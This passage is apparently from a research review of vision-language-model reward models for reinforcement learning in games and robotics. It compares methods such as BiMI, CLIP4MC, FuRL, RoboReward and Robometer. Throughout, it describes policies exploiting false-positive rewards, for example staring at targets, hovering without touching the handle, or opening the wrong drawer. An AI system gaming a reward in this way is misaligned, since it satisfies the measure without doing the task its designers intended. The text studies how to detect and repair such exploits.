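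The theorem also doesn't match the experiments, because it requires the agent to discount future rewards by βγ, while the paper's training procedure uses γ. Huang and colleagues analyse only the bias and leave the other part of the loss to the learning algorithm. Missing rewards can do the most damage in that other part, since an agent that never finds the goal remains far from the best policy even if the bias is zero. The agents with no added reward failed in this way.

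A simpler argument in the paper is that false positives slow learning by narrowing the gap between the returns of good and bad policies, whereas false negatives leave the gap unchanged. But false negatives can narrow it too. If a good policy earns 10 and a bad one earns 2, either raising the bad return to 5 or lowering the good one to 7 shrinks the gap from 8 to 5. Unlike false negatives, false positives also pull the policy towards the bad behaviour.

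### BiMI, a threshold with a frequency penalty

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), changes how the score becomes a reward without retraining the model. For instruction $l$ and recent play $\tau$, with a model score $r(\tau,l)$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{BiMI}}(\tau,l) = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[r(\tau,l) \ge \hat q] - p(l),\; 0\big)$$

The first term is 1 if the score reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. The second, $p(l)$, is the share of steps at which the previous version of the policy passed the threshold for that instruction. It is a simplified form of the mutual information between instruction and behaviour. If the previous policy passed the threshold at 60% of steps, reaching it earns a reward of 0.4, compared with 0.98 if it passed at only 2%. The agent gets the reward once, and the reward model then switches to the next instruction.

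The researchers choose the threshold from the scores of correct pairs, so that it accepts a certain share of them. This directly controls only the false negatives. The number of failures that pass depends on how high the failures score, and the altered pairs scored high. (The paper describes the threshold as the 90th percentile of the correct pairs' scores, which would reject about 90% of them. The reported recall of around 95% or more suggests that the threshold actually used was much lower.)

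BiMI limits the reward a policy can get from a compositional error but doesn't correct the error. At any point in training, $p(l)$ is the same for every scene, so a scene with a higher score never gets less reward than one with a lower score. If the model scores the wrong stack of cubes above the right one for some instruction, the wrong stack still gets at least as much reward. BiMI helps by removing the reward for failures below the threshold and preventing repeated rewards for failures above it.

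The frequency penalty has a similar limitation, because it can't distinguish a common false signal from a common success. A policy that triggers a false positive at only a few steps per episode keeps nearly the full reward.

These are the scores with BiMI, and with the threshold alone:

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixl2R, threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
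| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.8 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, threshold only | 0.151 | 29.8 | 11.2 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.3 | 13.2 |

Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 44.5% over the original VLM rewards. Nearly all of it comes from Minigrid, where the scores rose by 199% for Pixl2R and 74% for ELLM-. Across the other two games, the average change was about −2%.

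Most of the average gain came from the threshold, which alone improved the scores by 36.5%. Adding the frequency penalty raised them by a further 3% to 20% in Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid, but lowered them by 16% and 26% in Crafter. The agent in Crafter has to repeat tasks such as drinking water to survive, and the penalty reduces the reward for repeating them.

BiMI compares less well with agents that had no VLM reward. In Minigrid, BiMI with the novelty bonus scored 57.8 and 56.3, barely above the 55.6 of the novelty bonus alone, so the repair removed the harm but added almost no benefit. In Crafter, every version remained well below the agent with no added reward. The instructions clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge, where scores were 53% and 60% above the novelty bonus alone. Rewards for falling off cliffs nearly disappeared in that game, and the agents got the key in the first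 room more often.

It's also uncertain whether fewer false positives explain the gain in Minigrid, where missed completions were so common. BiMI lets the agent advance to the next instruction after a single signal, instead of requiring it to collect 2.0 first. This could help an agent that used to get stuck because its scores were too low, even if the number of false positives stayed the same. Testing the threshold with the old rule would separate the two effects.

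Accepting only confident judgments also works with text-generating VLMs. *VLAW* (2026) found that requiring a probability of at least 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced false positives on a hand-labelled set of 40 robot trajectories.

Potential shaping, described in the section on reward distances, gives stronger protection when the environment also provides a true reward. Suppose a VLM wrongly assigns a failed state a potential of 1, and the agent arrives from a state with potential 0. With γ = 0.99, the agent gets a shaping reward of 0.99 on arrival, loses 0.01 for every step it stays, and loses 1 if it leaves for another state with potential 0. If it stays forever, the shaping reward adds up to zero after discounting, so the false positive can't change which policy is best.

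*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested this on simulated robot tasks. Shaping sped up learning in every task, while directly using a reward learned from VLM feedback interfered with learning in three of them. Shaping can't replace the true reward, though, because a shaped VLM score on its own gives the agent no reason to prefer completing the task over failing it.

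## Task-specific reward tuning in Minecraft and Meta-World

Researchers can tune a reward model to a task once, before the policy starts learning, or keep tuning it during training. Only tuning during training can correct a false positive that the policy finds as it learns, and this requires a signal that identifies failed attempts. CLIP4MC, a reward model for Minecraft, is tuned beforehand. FuRL, a method for simulated robot arms, tunes during training and uses the true reward to separate successes from failures.

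### MineCLIP and CLIP4MC

CLIP4MC builds on MineCLIP, which Fan, Wang and colleagues trained on 640,000 short YouTube clips of Minecraft and their transcripts (*MINEDOJO*, 2022). MineCLIP works like CLIP but compares a sentence with the agent's last 16 frames instead of a single image. On eight tasks where the game can check success, agents trained with MineCLIP plus a reward for success reached success rates of up to 83.5%. Agents trained with ordinary CLIP never succeeded, perhaps because Minecraft's animals look unlike real ones.

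For tasks the game can't check, such as digging a hole, MineCLIP provided both the training reward and the measure of success. By that measure, the success rate for digging was 91.6%. MineCLIP's labels had matched human labels almost perfectly on 200 trajectories of this task, half of them failures. But an agent trained to raise MineCLIP's score could find other kinds of failure that MineCLIP would mislabel as successes.

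MineCLIP also gives similar scores whenever the target is in view, whether it is near or far. To make the score reflect progress, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, assumed that an agent is further along when it is closer to its target, and used the target's size on screen as a stand-in. They adapted MineCLIP to draw a box around the object that a clip's transcript mentions. They then trained CLIP4MC on clips and transcripts, but sometimes deliberately treated a matching clip as a mismatch. If the box covers a share $x$ of the image, the probability of this is

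$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5 \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{x}{0.02}\right)$$

A clip with no visible target is labeled a mismatch half the time, and one whose target covers 1% of the image a quarter of the time. The model therefore learns to give lower scores to distant targets. The probability of a mismatch label falls to zero at 2% of the image, a square of about 29 pixels a side, so the rule does not favor a target that fills the screen over one that is moderately close. The researchers first tried giving clips with small or no visible targets less weight, but training still separated them from mismatched clips.

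Jiang and colleagues also retrained MineCLIP itself on their cleaned data, to separate the effect of the data from that of the rule. These are the success rates in percent, with standard errors over four runs:

| Task | Official MineCLIP | Retrained MineCLIP | CLIP4MC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milk a cow | 84.1 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.5 ± 2.0 |
| Shear wool | 73.2 ± 1.8 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 74.6 ± 2.1 |
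| Combat a spider | 82.7 ± 2.5 | 75.4 ± 10.1 | 85.8 ± 0.9 |
| Combat a zombie | 57.4 ± 3.7 | 63.6 ± 8.7 | 70.4 ± 8.3 |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 ± 11.1 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 39.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 ± 16.7 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 45.9 ± 7.2 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 30.6 ± 8.4 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 26.1 ± 3.5 |

The change helped with hunting, where animals flee after the first hit and the agent has to chase them. The average hunting success rate rose from 10.4% to 35.6%, with 9.5 points of the gain coming from the cleaner data and 15.7 from the size rule. The size rule's gain is a little over twice its standard error, so the rule probably helps, though the evidence is weak for any single animal except the cow. The researchers chose the checkpoints of their own two models by how well agents trained with them performed, an advantage the official model didn't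 have.

Milking and shearing hardly changed because they don't involve a chase. The rule is also little help in the combat tasks, where the monsters come to the agent. It can't help with digging a hole, because there is no hole to measure until the agent has dug one.

Jiang and colleagues also report that a model can be better at retrieval but worse for training policies. Their data selection favoured clips in which the named object looked large. MineCLIP retrained without this filter was slightly better at finding the right clip for a transcript (14.1% against 13.1% with it). Agents trained on it did worse at milking (80.7% against 84.4%) but slightly better at shearing, and the difference in cow hunting was well within the noise. The researchers also chose separate checkpoints for the retrieval and policy tests. The results are weak evidence that the two goals conflict, but they do show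 that better retrieval brought no clear benefit to the policy.

The learning algorithm may matter more than any of these changes. Agents trained with the official MineCLIP reward succeeded at hunting a cow 83.5% of the time in Fan and colleagues' experiments, 11.6% in Jiang and colleagues', and 3.8% in Jiang and Lu's *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Fan and colleagues trained one agent on four animal tasks together and had it imitate its own highest-scoring attempts, which may explain part of the difference. The official MineCLIP's score on a fixed set of clips would be the same whichever algorithm was used to train the agent.

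### What a policy gains from a large target

Jiang and colleagues plotted the cow's size against the reward over 5,000 steps of a cow hunt. On a logarithmic scale that emphasizes small sizes, the correlation was 0.62 for the official MineCLIP, 0.66 for the retrained version and 0.81 for CLIP4MC. Size therefore explains 38% of the variance in the official model's reward and 66% in CLIP4MC's. The three models rank in the same order on hunting success. But size is itself a proxy, and CLIP4MC's higher correlation is expected because it learned from the same kind of size estimate.

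A plot of cow sizes also can't reveal errors unrelated to cows. Agents trained to hunt chickens with the official MineCLIP reward kept looking at the sky, and none succeeded. The researchers infer that mismatched transcripts in the original data caused the sky to earn a high reward. Agents trained with the reward model built on cleaned data did better, so in this case better data seems to have fixed a false positive that a policy had found.

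With CLIP4MC, the obvious exploit is to walk up to a cow and stand there looking at it. The VLM reward is never negative and has a weight of 0.1, so it adds less than 0.1 per step. With the discount factor of 0.99, staring forever yields a total of less than 10, while killing the cow yields 100. The best policy therefore still kills the cow if it can do so reliably. Attacking is riskier for an unskilled agent, because hitting the cow makes it run away and look smaller on the screen. If a failed attack meant losing the cow for good, and staring yielded close to the maximum, attacking would be the better choice only with a success rate above about 10%.

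This protection comes from the weights rather than from CLIP4MC. At a weight of 1, staring could be worth nearly 100, as much as a kill. The researchers tried weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on two tasks with all three models, and 0.1 worked best in five of the six comparisons.

Jiang and Lu tested a reward for size more directly. They left MineCLIP's weights unchanged, used it to locate the target, and rewarded the agent for the target's area, with more weight near the centre of the view. Success rates were 71% for cows, 69% for sheep, 58% for pigs and 30% for chickens. These are higher than CLIP4MC's, although the two studies aren't strictly comparable. Much of CLIP4MC's benefit may therefore come from information about size, which an agent can get without tuning the model.

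They also found a likely exploit. With two target animals present, removing the extra weight on the centre of the screen cut the success rate from 67.0% to 14.5% for cows and from 82.3% to 59.8% for sheep. Jiang and Lu suggest that the agent kept both animals in view to collect more reward and so didn't approach either. The cow results varied widely between runs, but the explanation is consistent with how the reward works, since two distant animals can cover as much of the screen as one closer animal.

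A designer can also stop rewarding the agent for staring at a view it has already reached. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) does this by giving a MineCLIP reward only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. An agent can still walk towards a false positive, but it can collect that reward only once.

### How FuRL tunes during training

Meta-World is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or pressing a button. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a VLM reward could lead the arm into a bad position and keep it there. In the door task, the arm moved to where the gripper would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. They also found that a partly trained policy that never succeeded sometimes reached states that scored at least as high as an expert policy's completed task.

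FuRL starts from LIV, a relative of CLIP made for robots, and works as follows:

1. Freeze LIV and add a small two-layer network after each of its encoders. The reward is the cosine similarity between the outputs of these two networks, and only they change during tuning.
2. Until the agent first succeeds, compare pairs of images from failed attempts. Train the networks to give a higher score to the image that LIV places closer to a picture of the finished task.
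3. During this period, let two policies take turns controlling the arm, switching after 50 to 200 steps. One learns from the true reward plus the VLM reward, the other from the true reward alone, and both learn from all the data.
4. Once there are successes, train the networks to score images from successful attempts above images from failed ones, and later images in a success above earlier ones.
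5. After collecting 2,500 images from successes, stop switching and continue with the policy that uses the VLM reward.

The loss for a pair of images is

$$\max\big(0,\; r(\text{worse}) - r(\text{better}) + 0.1\big)$$

If a failed attempt scores 0.32 and a successful one 0.30, the loss is 0.12, and it falls to zero once the successful attempt scores 0.1 higher than the failed one. When the policy finds a new false positive, FuRL adds its images to the failures, and further tuning lowers their score relative to the successes. Self-Cap similarly uses captions from earlier policies, but FuRL repeats the repair throughout training. CLIP4MC has no such correction because its weights are fixed before the agent starts.

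The fourth step depends on the true reward, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. FuRL therefore needs a program that already recognizes success, and it helps the agent find success sooner.

### What tuning and switching each contribute

Fu and colleagues trained five runs on each of ten tasks, with the goal position fixed within each run. These are the success rates in percent for four of the tasks and the average over all ten:

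| Agent | Button press | Door open | Push | Window open | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward only | 0 | 50 | 0 | 80 | 37 |
| With LIV reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 28 |
| With LIV reward and switching | 60 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 54 |
| FuRL without goal picture | 80 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| FuRL | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 76 |

(Each run either succeeds or fails in the final evaluation, so five runs can't give 50%. One entry may be wrong, but correcting it would barely change the average.)

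The plain LIV reward did more harm than good on average. Its weight was only 0.05, so it could change the reward by at most 0.1 per step, compared with 1 for success. An agent that could reach and hold a successful state reasonably quickly would still earn more by doing so, so the LIV reward probably hurt by keeping agents from finding such a state.

Switching policies raised the average from 28% to 54%, and adding the tuning raised it to 76%. Without switching, the FuRL agent failed completely at pressing the button and opening the door, because most of the tuning can't begin until some policy succeeds. Removing only the tuning made the agent learn more slowly or less reliably.

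In another ablation, FuRL without LIV's pretrained representation did worse than full FuRL but still beat the agent trained on the true reward alone. So part of the gain comes from learning a new reward from labelled successes and failures, which doesn't require a VLM that understands the task. With CLIP in place of LIV, FuRL scored 70%, against 38% for the plain CLIP reward, so the method doesn't depend on LIV in particular.

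The gain shrank when the goal moved between episodes. In that setting, FuRL averaged 64.6%, compared with 57.4% for LIV with switching and 49.8% for the true reward alone. On the push task, FuRL fell from 80% to 6%. The learned policy pushed the object without grasping it, which is less reliable over longer distances, and the arm sometimes blocked the camera's view of the goal.

In the same comparison, baseline projection and the plain VLM reward it builds on both scored 0% on every task. But the agents trained with these two rewards never received the true reward, unlike all the agents in the table, so the gap doesn't measure how much better FuRL's repair is.

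FuRL also has little to learn from when success is rare, and switching to a second policy helps only if that policy can sometimes succeed. In *MVR*, Luo and colleagues suggest that this hampered FuRL on a set of difficult humanoid tasks, where the agents seldom found a successful trajectory.

Tuning the VLM reward during training makes reward hacking harder to detect. If the reward rises, the agent may be finding higher-scoring states, or the tuning may have raised the scores of the same states. Researchers could freeze the final reward, train a new policy on it without the true reward, and track returns under both. This would test whether the repaired reward is robust or still needs correcting as the policy changes.

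### Rewards along an expert trajectory

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) plotted several VLM rewards while an expert policy pressed the button. The rewards fluctuated strongly and sometimes dropped as the arm approached its goal. Even LIV and FuRL did this, and both stayed negative throughout. The negative values matter little in episodes of fixed length, but the fluctuations can penalize a step in the right direction.

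Fu and colleagues had plotted a FuRL reward for the same task and found it generally higher near the goal. The settings may explain some of the difference, since Zhou and colleagues list a margin of 0.25 in FuRL's loss instead of 0.1. Fu and colleagues' agents pressed the button in all five runs, so a reward can track an expert's progress imperfectly and still help a policy, at least when the policy also gets the true reward. A reward that tracks an expert's progress well can also mislead a policy, because an expert trajectory contains none of the failures that the policy might exploit.

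Zhou and colleagues tune CLIP once, on 500 simulator images taken from different camera angles. Before tuning, CLIP's image vectors clustered by camera angle rather than by task. Tuning separates the scene from the viewpoint, and the reward uses only the scene part. Tuning takes about two hours, and the model stays fixed afterward.

The rest of MARVL changes how the score becomes a reward. It splits each task into stages with their own descriptions and goal pictures, then applies a form of baseline projection. For images, the method draws a line from the starting picture to the goal picture and shrinks everything at right angles to it by 80%. Zhou and colleagues prove that the reward then rises with progress once enough noise is gone, but they assume that movement along the line already tracks progress on average. An arm that reached its final position without opening the door might also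 move far along that line. Splitting the task into stages could prevent this if one of the goal pictures showed the gripper on the handle.

Finally, MARVL sets a threshold $\theta$ at the 97th percentile of the scores from the first 10,000 steps, and converts each score $r$ into

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-100(r-\theta)}}$$

A score 0.02 below the threshold gives 0.12, and one 0.02 above it gives 0.88. Like BiMI's threshold, this mapping removes small rewards for irrelevant actions, but it still rewards a failed state that scores well above the threshold.

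On eight Meta-World tasks, agents trained with MARVL succeeded more often and learned faster than those trained with FuRL. The MARVL agents matched agents trained on the simulator's hand-written reward at pressing the button and closing the window, and beat them at pushing and opening the door. All of these agents also received the true reward for success. Removing the threshold made performance collapse on the button task, while removing either the projection or the stages mostly slowed learning. The tuning itself also helped on a different simulated robot, where agents trained with untuned CLIP did much worse.

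These results suggest that continuous tuning isn't necessary to beat FuRL when researchers can supply good stages and goal pictures. They don't show which kind of tuning is better, because MARVL also changes several other things. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, 2025) compared training losses while holding the model, data and tasks constant. A simple ranking loss agreed better with the true reward and with expert progress than newer methods did, so some of the reported advances may come from differences in data or model design.

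### Tuning during training without the true reward

*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces labelled successes with known properties of the task. In CartPole, for instance, a pole leaning 15 degrees left is as good as one leaning 15 degrees right, so the paper's method, SAFT, trains the model to score mirrored images alike. In tasks such as MountainCar, SAFT trains the reward to change in proportion to the state. Neither rule requires the true reward while the policy is learning.

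They measured the EPIC distance to the true reward and also trained policies:

| Task | EPIC distance before SAFT | EPIC distance after SAFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| MountainCar | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Reach (robot arm) | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| ReposeCube (robot hand) | 0.296 | 0.261 |

The distance fell on every task, and policies trained with SAFT learned faster than those trained with the original model or with baseline projection. Here the static improvement came with better policies. However, the researchers had first trained the VLM on the true reward until it could partly solve each task, so the results don't show that SAFT can repair an ordinary CLIP reward.

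The rules also don't correct some false positives. If the model gives a high score to a failed state, SAFT may give that state's mirror image the same high score. A reward can also change smoothly and still peak in the wrong place. Koussios and colleagues found that SAFT could not produce a successful policy when the starting model was too far from the true reward.

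## Robot reward models trained on relabelled failures

FuRL and MARVL tune a reward for one task at a time. In 2026, researchers also released general reward models for robots, meant to score tasks outside their training data. These are text-generating VLMs rather than CLIP-style encoders. RoboReward, for example, takes a video and an instruction and outputs a score such as "4". The repair is the same kind as NegCLIP's, because training adds instructions that almost fit the video but are wrong.

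### Making failures from successful videos

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them sees few failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failure examples from successful videos by either changing the instruction or cutting the video short. Scores run from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets partial credit if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and no credit if the instruction is to clean the pot.

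One language model described the video and planned instructions for scores 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning closer to success. Another wrote the instructions, and the first then rejected inconsistent sets. The researchers also added RoboArena, a collection of human-scored real attempts by robot policies that includes many natural failures. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, on 45,072 examples and left its image encoder unchanged.

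Their benchmark compares 22 models on 2,831 episodes whose labels a person has checked. The measure is the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, so lower is better. These are some of the results:

| Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
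| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboReward 4B, trained without artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Leaving out the artificial failures raises the 4B model's average error over 23 datasets from 0.845 to 1.450, but it changes almost nothing on RoboArena, where the failures are natural (0.806 against 0.797). RoboArena counts for only 1/23 of the average, although it supplies 1,000 of the episodes. In the other 22 datasets, the failures come from the same relabelling and cutting as the training data. This resembles the older caption benchmarks, on which models did best against the kind of wrong caption they had trained on. Lee and colleagues argue that RoboArena covers only one robot platform and that the artificial failures are needed for the others. They may be right, but the benchmark has no natural failures from those other robots to test this.

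### The case for static accuracy

In their real-robot experiments, the more accurate reward model also trained the better policies. Lee and colleagues started from a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained it further on two tasks, with a single reward at the end of each episode. These are success rates over 20 trials:

| Reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
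| Starting policy | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Gemini made large mistakes. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, a 2 to one that opened it, and a 5 to one that left a monkey hanging above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the closed-drawer video, it wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled, apparently filling in how such videos usually end.

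Two reward models could be in the right order by chance, but Lee and colleagues had already run a larger comparison on three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They fine-tuned a VLM on the simulator's own progress scores and saved checkpoints along the way. They measured the error of the original model and each checkpoint on held-out episodes, and trained policies on all of these rewards until the policies stopped improving. The correlation between accuracy and policy success was 0.83, so accuracy explains about 69% of the variance in success. The researchers conclude that held-out accuracy is an effective signal of how well a policy will do.

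*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for a different reward model. Robometer also builds on Qwen3-VL, but it estimates progress and success through small added networks instead of writing a score. It was trained on over a million trajectories, including failed ones. In part of its training, it learns to choose which of two videos better fits an instruction. The wrong video may show a failed attempt, a different task, or a success partly played backwards.

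To find out which parts of this training mattered, they trained three smaller versions on LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark, and tested them on unseen tasks. The ranking score below measures how well a model orders failed and successful attempts, from −1 to 1. The progress score is the correlation between time and predicted progress in a successful video.

| Training | Progress score | Ranking score |
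| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| With comparisons between videos | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 |

On two tasks, policies learned fastest with the last version, two to four times as fast as with the true reward for success alone. These policies started from scratch, so the result doesn't depend on demonstrations. Adding comparisons improved the ranking but lowered the progress score, so the choice of static score also matters. The researchers picked tasks that a policy eventually masters with the true reward, so the experiment measures how fast policies learn and not whether they settle on behavior that the reward model wrongly scores as success.

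On a real robot, Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward stayed at 20%. These results again agree with a static test, in which Robometer had a ranking score of 0.64 and RoboReward 4B had 0.50. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

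### What the correlation of 0.83 covers

The Robomimic comparison is mostly between checkpoints of one model, which share data and design and differ mainly in how long they trained. An early checkpoint probably makes more errors of every kind than a late one, so almost any measure of accuracy would rank them sensibly. A repair usually reduces some errors but leaves or adds others, so the correlation is weak evidence about comparisons involving repaired rewards. For example, baseline projection removes irrelevant background but can also discard information about whether the robot is in view.

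The untuned model may also account for much of the correlation. If it is much less accurate than every checkpoint and trains much worse policies, it raises the correlation even when accuracy hardly predicts which checkpoint trains better policies. Pooling the three tasks could also raise the correlation, because an easy task may have both more accurate rewards and more successful policies.

The optimization pressure was mild as well. The starting policy learned from demonstrations, and it produces actions by gradually refining random noise. The learning algorithm, DSRL, keeps this policy fixed and only learns which noise to give it. DSRL can make the policy's better behaviour more frequent, but it can't easily teach the arm behaviour that the policy never produces. Both groups also used DSRL in their real-robot experiments, and those with RoboReward 8B lasted only 6,000 steps, in episodes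 of at most 70 steps.

Finally, each Robomimic task has only one object for the robot to pick up, so a policy there can't be rewarded for picking up the wrong one. Even when a dataset includes wrong-object episodes, an average error can hide this mistake. Suppose a model gives a 5 instead of a 1 whenever the robot handles the wrong object, and scores every other episode correctly. If the robot handles the wrong object in 5% of episodes, the model's average error is 0.2, far lower than that of any of the 22 models on the benchmark.

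### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested both Robometer and RoboReward 8B on a task where this mistake is possible. A simulated robot has to open the middle of several drawers, and a wrong-object failure is an episode in which it opens the upper drawer instead. They trained all the weights of a policy that had learned from demonstrations, for 5,040 episodes per run. The starting policy opened the right drawer 17.2% of the time and the wrong one 14.1% of the time. These are the changes after training, in percentage points:

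| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The true return rose under both reward models, so neither case is reward hacking as this report defines it. But the policies also learned to open the wrong drawer, which training on the true reward hardly encouraged. Someone tracking only the success rate would miss this and conclude that both reward models had worked.

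The usual static test would not have given a warning either. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but when the failure was a wrong-object one, this fell to 53.9%, close to chance. The overall figure was high because most of the starting policy's failures were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer easily scored those below successes.

Wrong-object failures become more common even though Robometer scores them slightly below successes. This follows from the formula for the best policy under a penalty, given in the section on captioning. The formula weights the starting probability of each outcome by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. Under light pressure, an outcome therefore becomes more frequent whenever its average reward exceeds the average over everything the policy does, even if successes score higher.

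Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all episodes, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. If every episode scored the average for its kind and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to about 30%, and wrong-object failures from 14% to about 23%. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%. Training replaces useless attempts with ones that look like progress, including opening the wrong drawer.

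Luo and colleagues turned this into a static test. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and check whether wrong-object failures score above the average of the episodes those failures could replace. In all nine of their studies, the test correctly predicted whether these failures would increase, and seven of the predictions were made before training. In a set of smaller experiments on the drawer task, the gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the overall average correlated at 0.80 with the later change in wrong-object failures. The chance that a success outscores a wrong-object failure correlated at only 0.10 with that change.

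A static test can predict what a policy will learn, at least for a failure that researchers already know to look for. The test must use the behaviour of the policy they are about to train and measure that failure separately. A benchmark of other robots' videos does not meet either requirement.

In another of their tasks, similar to the two cubes, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a slightly different red cube nearby. The starting policy chooses a cube by its position, so each wrong stack takes the place of a right one. In one arrangement, Robometer scored wrong stacks at 0.67 on average and right ones at 0.55, and training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes were swapped, training eliminated wrong stacks. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one position, whichever red cube the robot used, so whether the policy learned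 the task depended on where the right cube was.

Keeping the policy fixed doesn't reliably prevent this. In 20 further runs with Robometer or LIV, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a small selector to choose among 24 noise sequences. On the stacking task, the selector saw the scene before choosing. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of the runs. In two drawer runs with Robometer, the selector settled on the highest-scoring sequences and success fell, which is reward hacking in the full sense. DSRL's restrictions may therefore reduce the risk without removing it.

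### Repairing the wrong-drawer reward

Luo and colleagues tried an obvious repair, a contrasting prompt, by subtracting the score for an instruction naming the upper drawer from the score for the real instruction. The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes, so using it would have made the reward worse. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still scored videos of the middle drawer higher. A contrasting prompt needs a positive $d$, in the notation of the section on hard negatives, and Robometer's $d$ was not positive for these two drawers.

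A different repair worked. After each episode, the researchers returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position in the simulator, rendered the pictures again and scored them with Robometer. If the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the new pictures showed all the drawers where they started. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as the true reward. This repair needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can move objects back.

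The result also held on a real robot. Policies trained in simulation on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% after training on the true reward and 10.8% with the repaired pictures. Success rates were similar, at 17.5%, 20.0% and 18.3% respectively.

Luo and colleagues recommend hard negatives in which the robot does the same thing to another object in the scene. Robometer's training pairs an instruction with a video of a different task, often in another scene, so the model can usually reject the video without working out which of several drawers the instruction refers to. RoboReward's relabelling is closer to the recommendation because it keeps the video and changes the instruction. But when its language model writes near-misses for scores 3 and 4, the prompt forbids switching to another instance of the object, such as from "cabinet" to "upper cabinet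 door". The rule is reasonable for those scores, since handling the wrong drawer should score 1, but it may leave few training examples that depend on telling similar objects apart.

### Rewriting the prompt to avoid false positives

Gumbsch and colleagues repair the instruction instead of the model. In their nut-assembly example from the first section, the policy collected more and more VLM reward without completing the task. A static test would have revealed this problem, because on clips from three demonstrations the VLM accepted 5.3% of the unfinished attempts and only 0.6% of the finished ones. The researchers asked the VLM for a reward at every step in this example, so the policy could collect the same false reward many times per episode. In their other experiments, the VLM gave one reward at the end.

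Demo2Reward cuts a few demonstrations into clips that end at different times, so each clip shows either an unfinished or a finished task. A second VLM receives the current instruction, its error rates and some of the mistakes, and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the new instruction if it scores better. It repeats this process 100 times in each of ten runs and picks the best result. The score is the share of unfinished clips rejected plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips accepted, so reducing false positives by one percentage point outweighs almost any loss of true positives.

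These are the shares of clips that the VLM accepted, before and after:

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted | Finished clips accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put can in container (Robomimic) | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Fit square nut on peg (Robomimic) | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Assemble nut (Meta-World) | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull box with stick (Meta-World) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

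Policies improved on both Robomimic tasks, although balanced accuracy fell from 87% to 84% for the can and from 66% to 53% for the square nut. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of finished clips accepted and the share of unfinished clips rejected. For the square nut, the repair lowered the true positive rate by 27 points and the false positive rate by only 1.4 points, and the policy still improved. This fits Huang and colleagues' argument that false positives do more harm than false negatives, at least when the policy can already succeed sometimes. This policy could, because it started from demonstrations.

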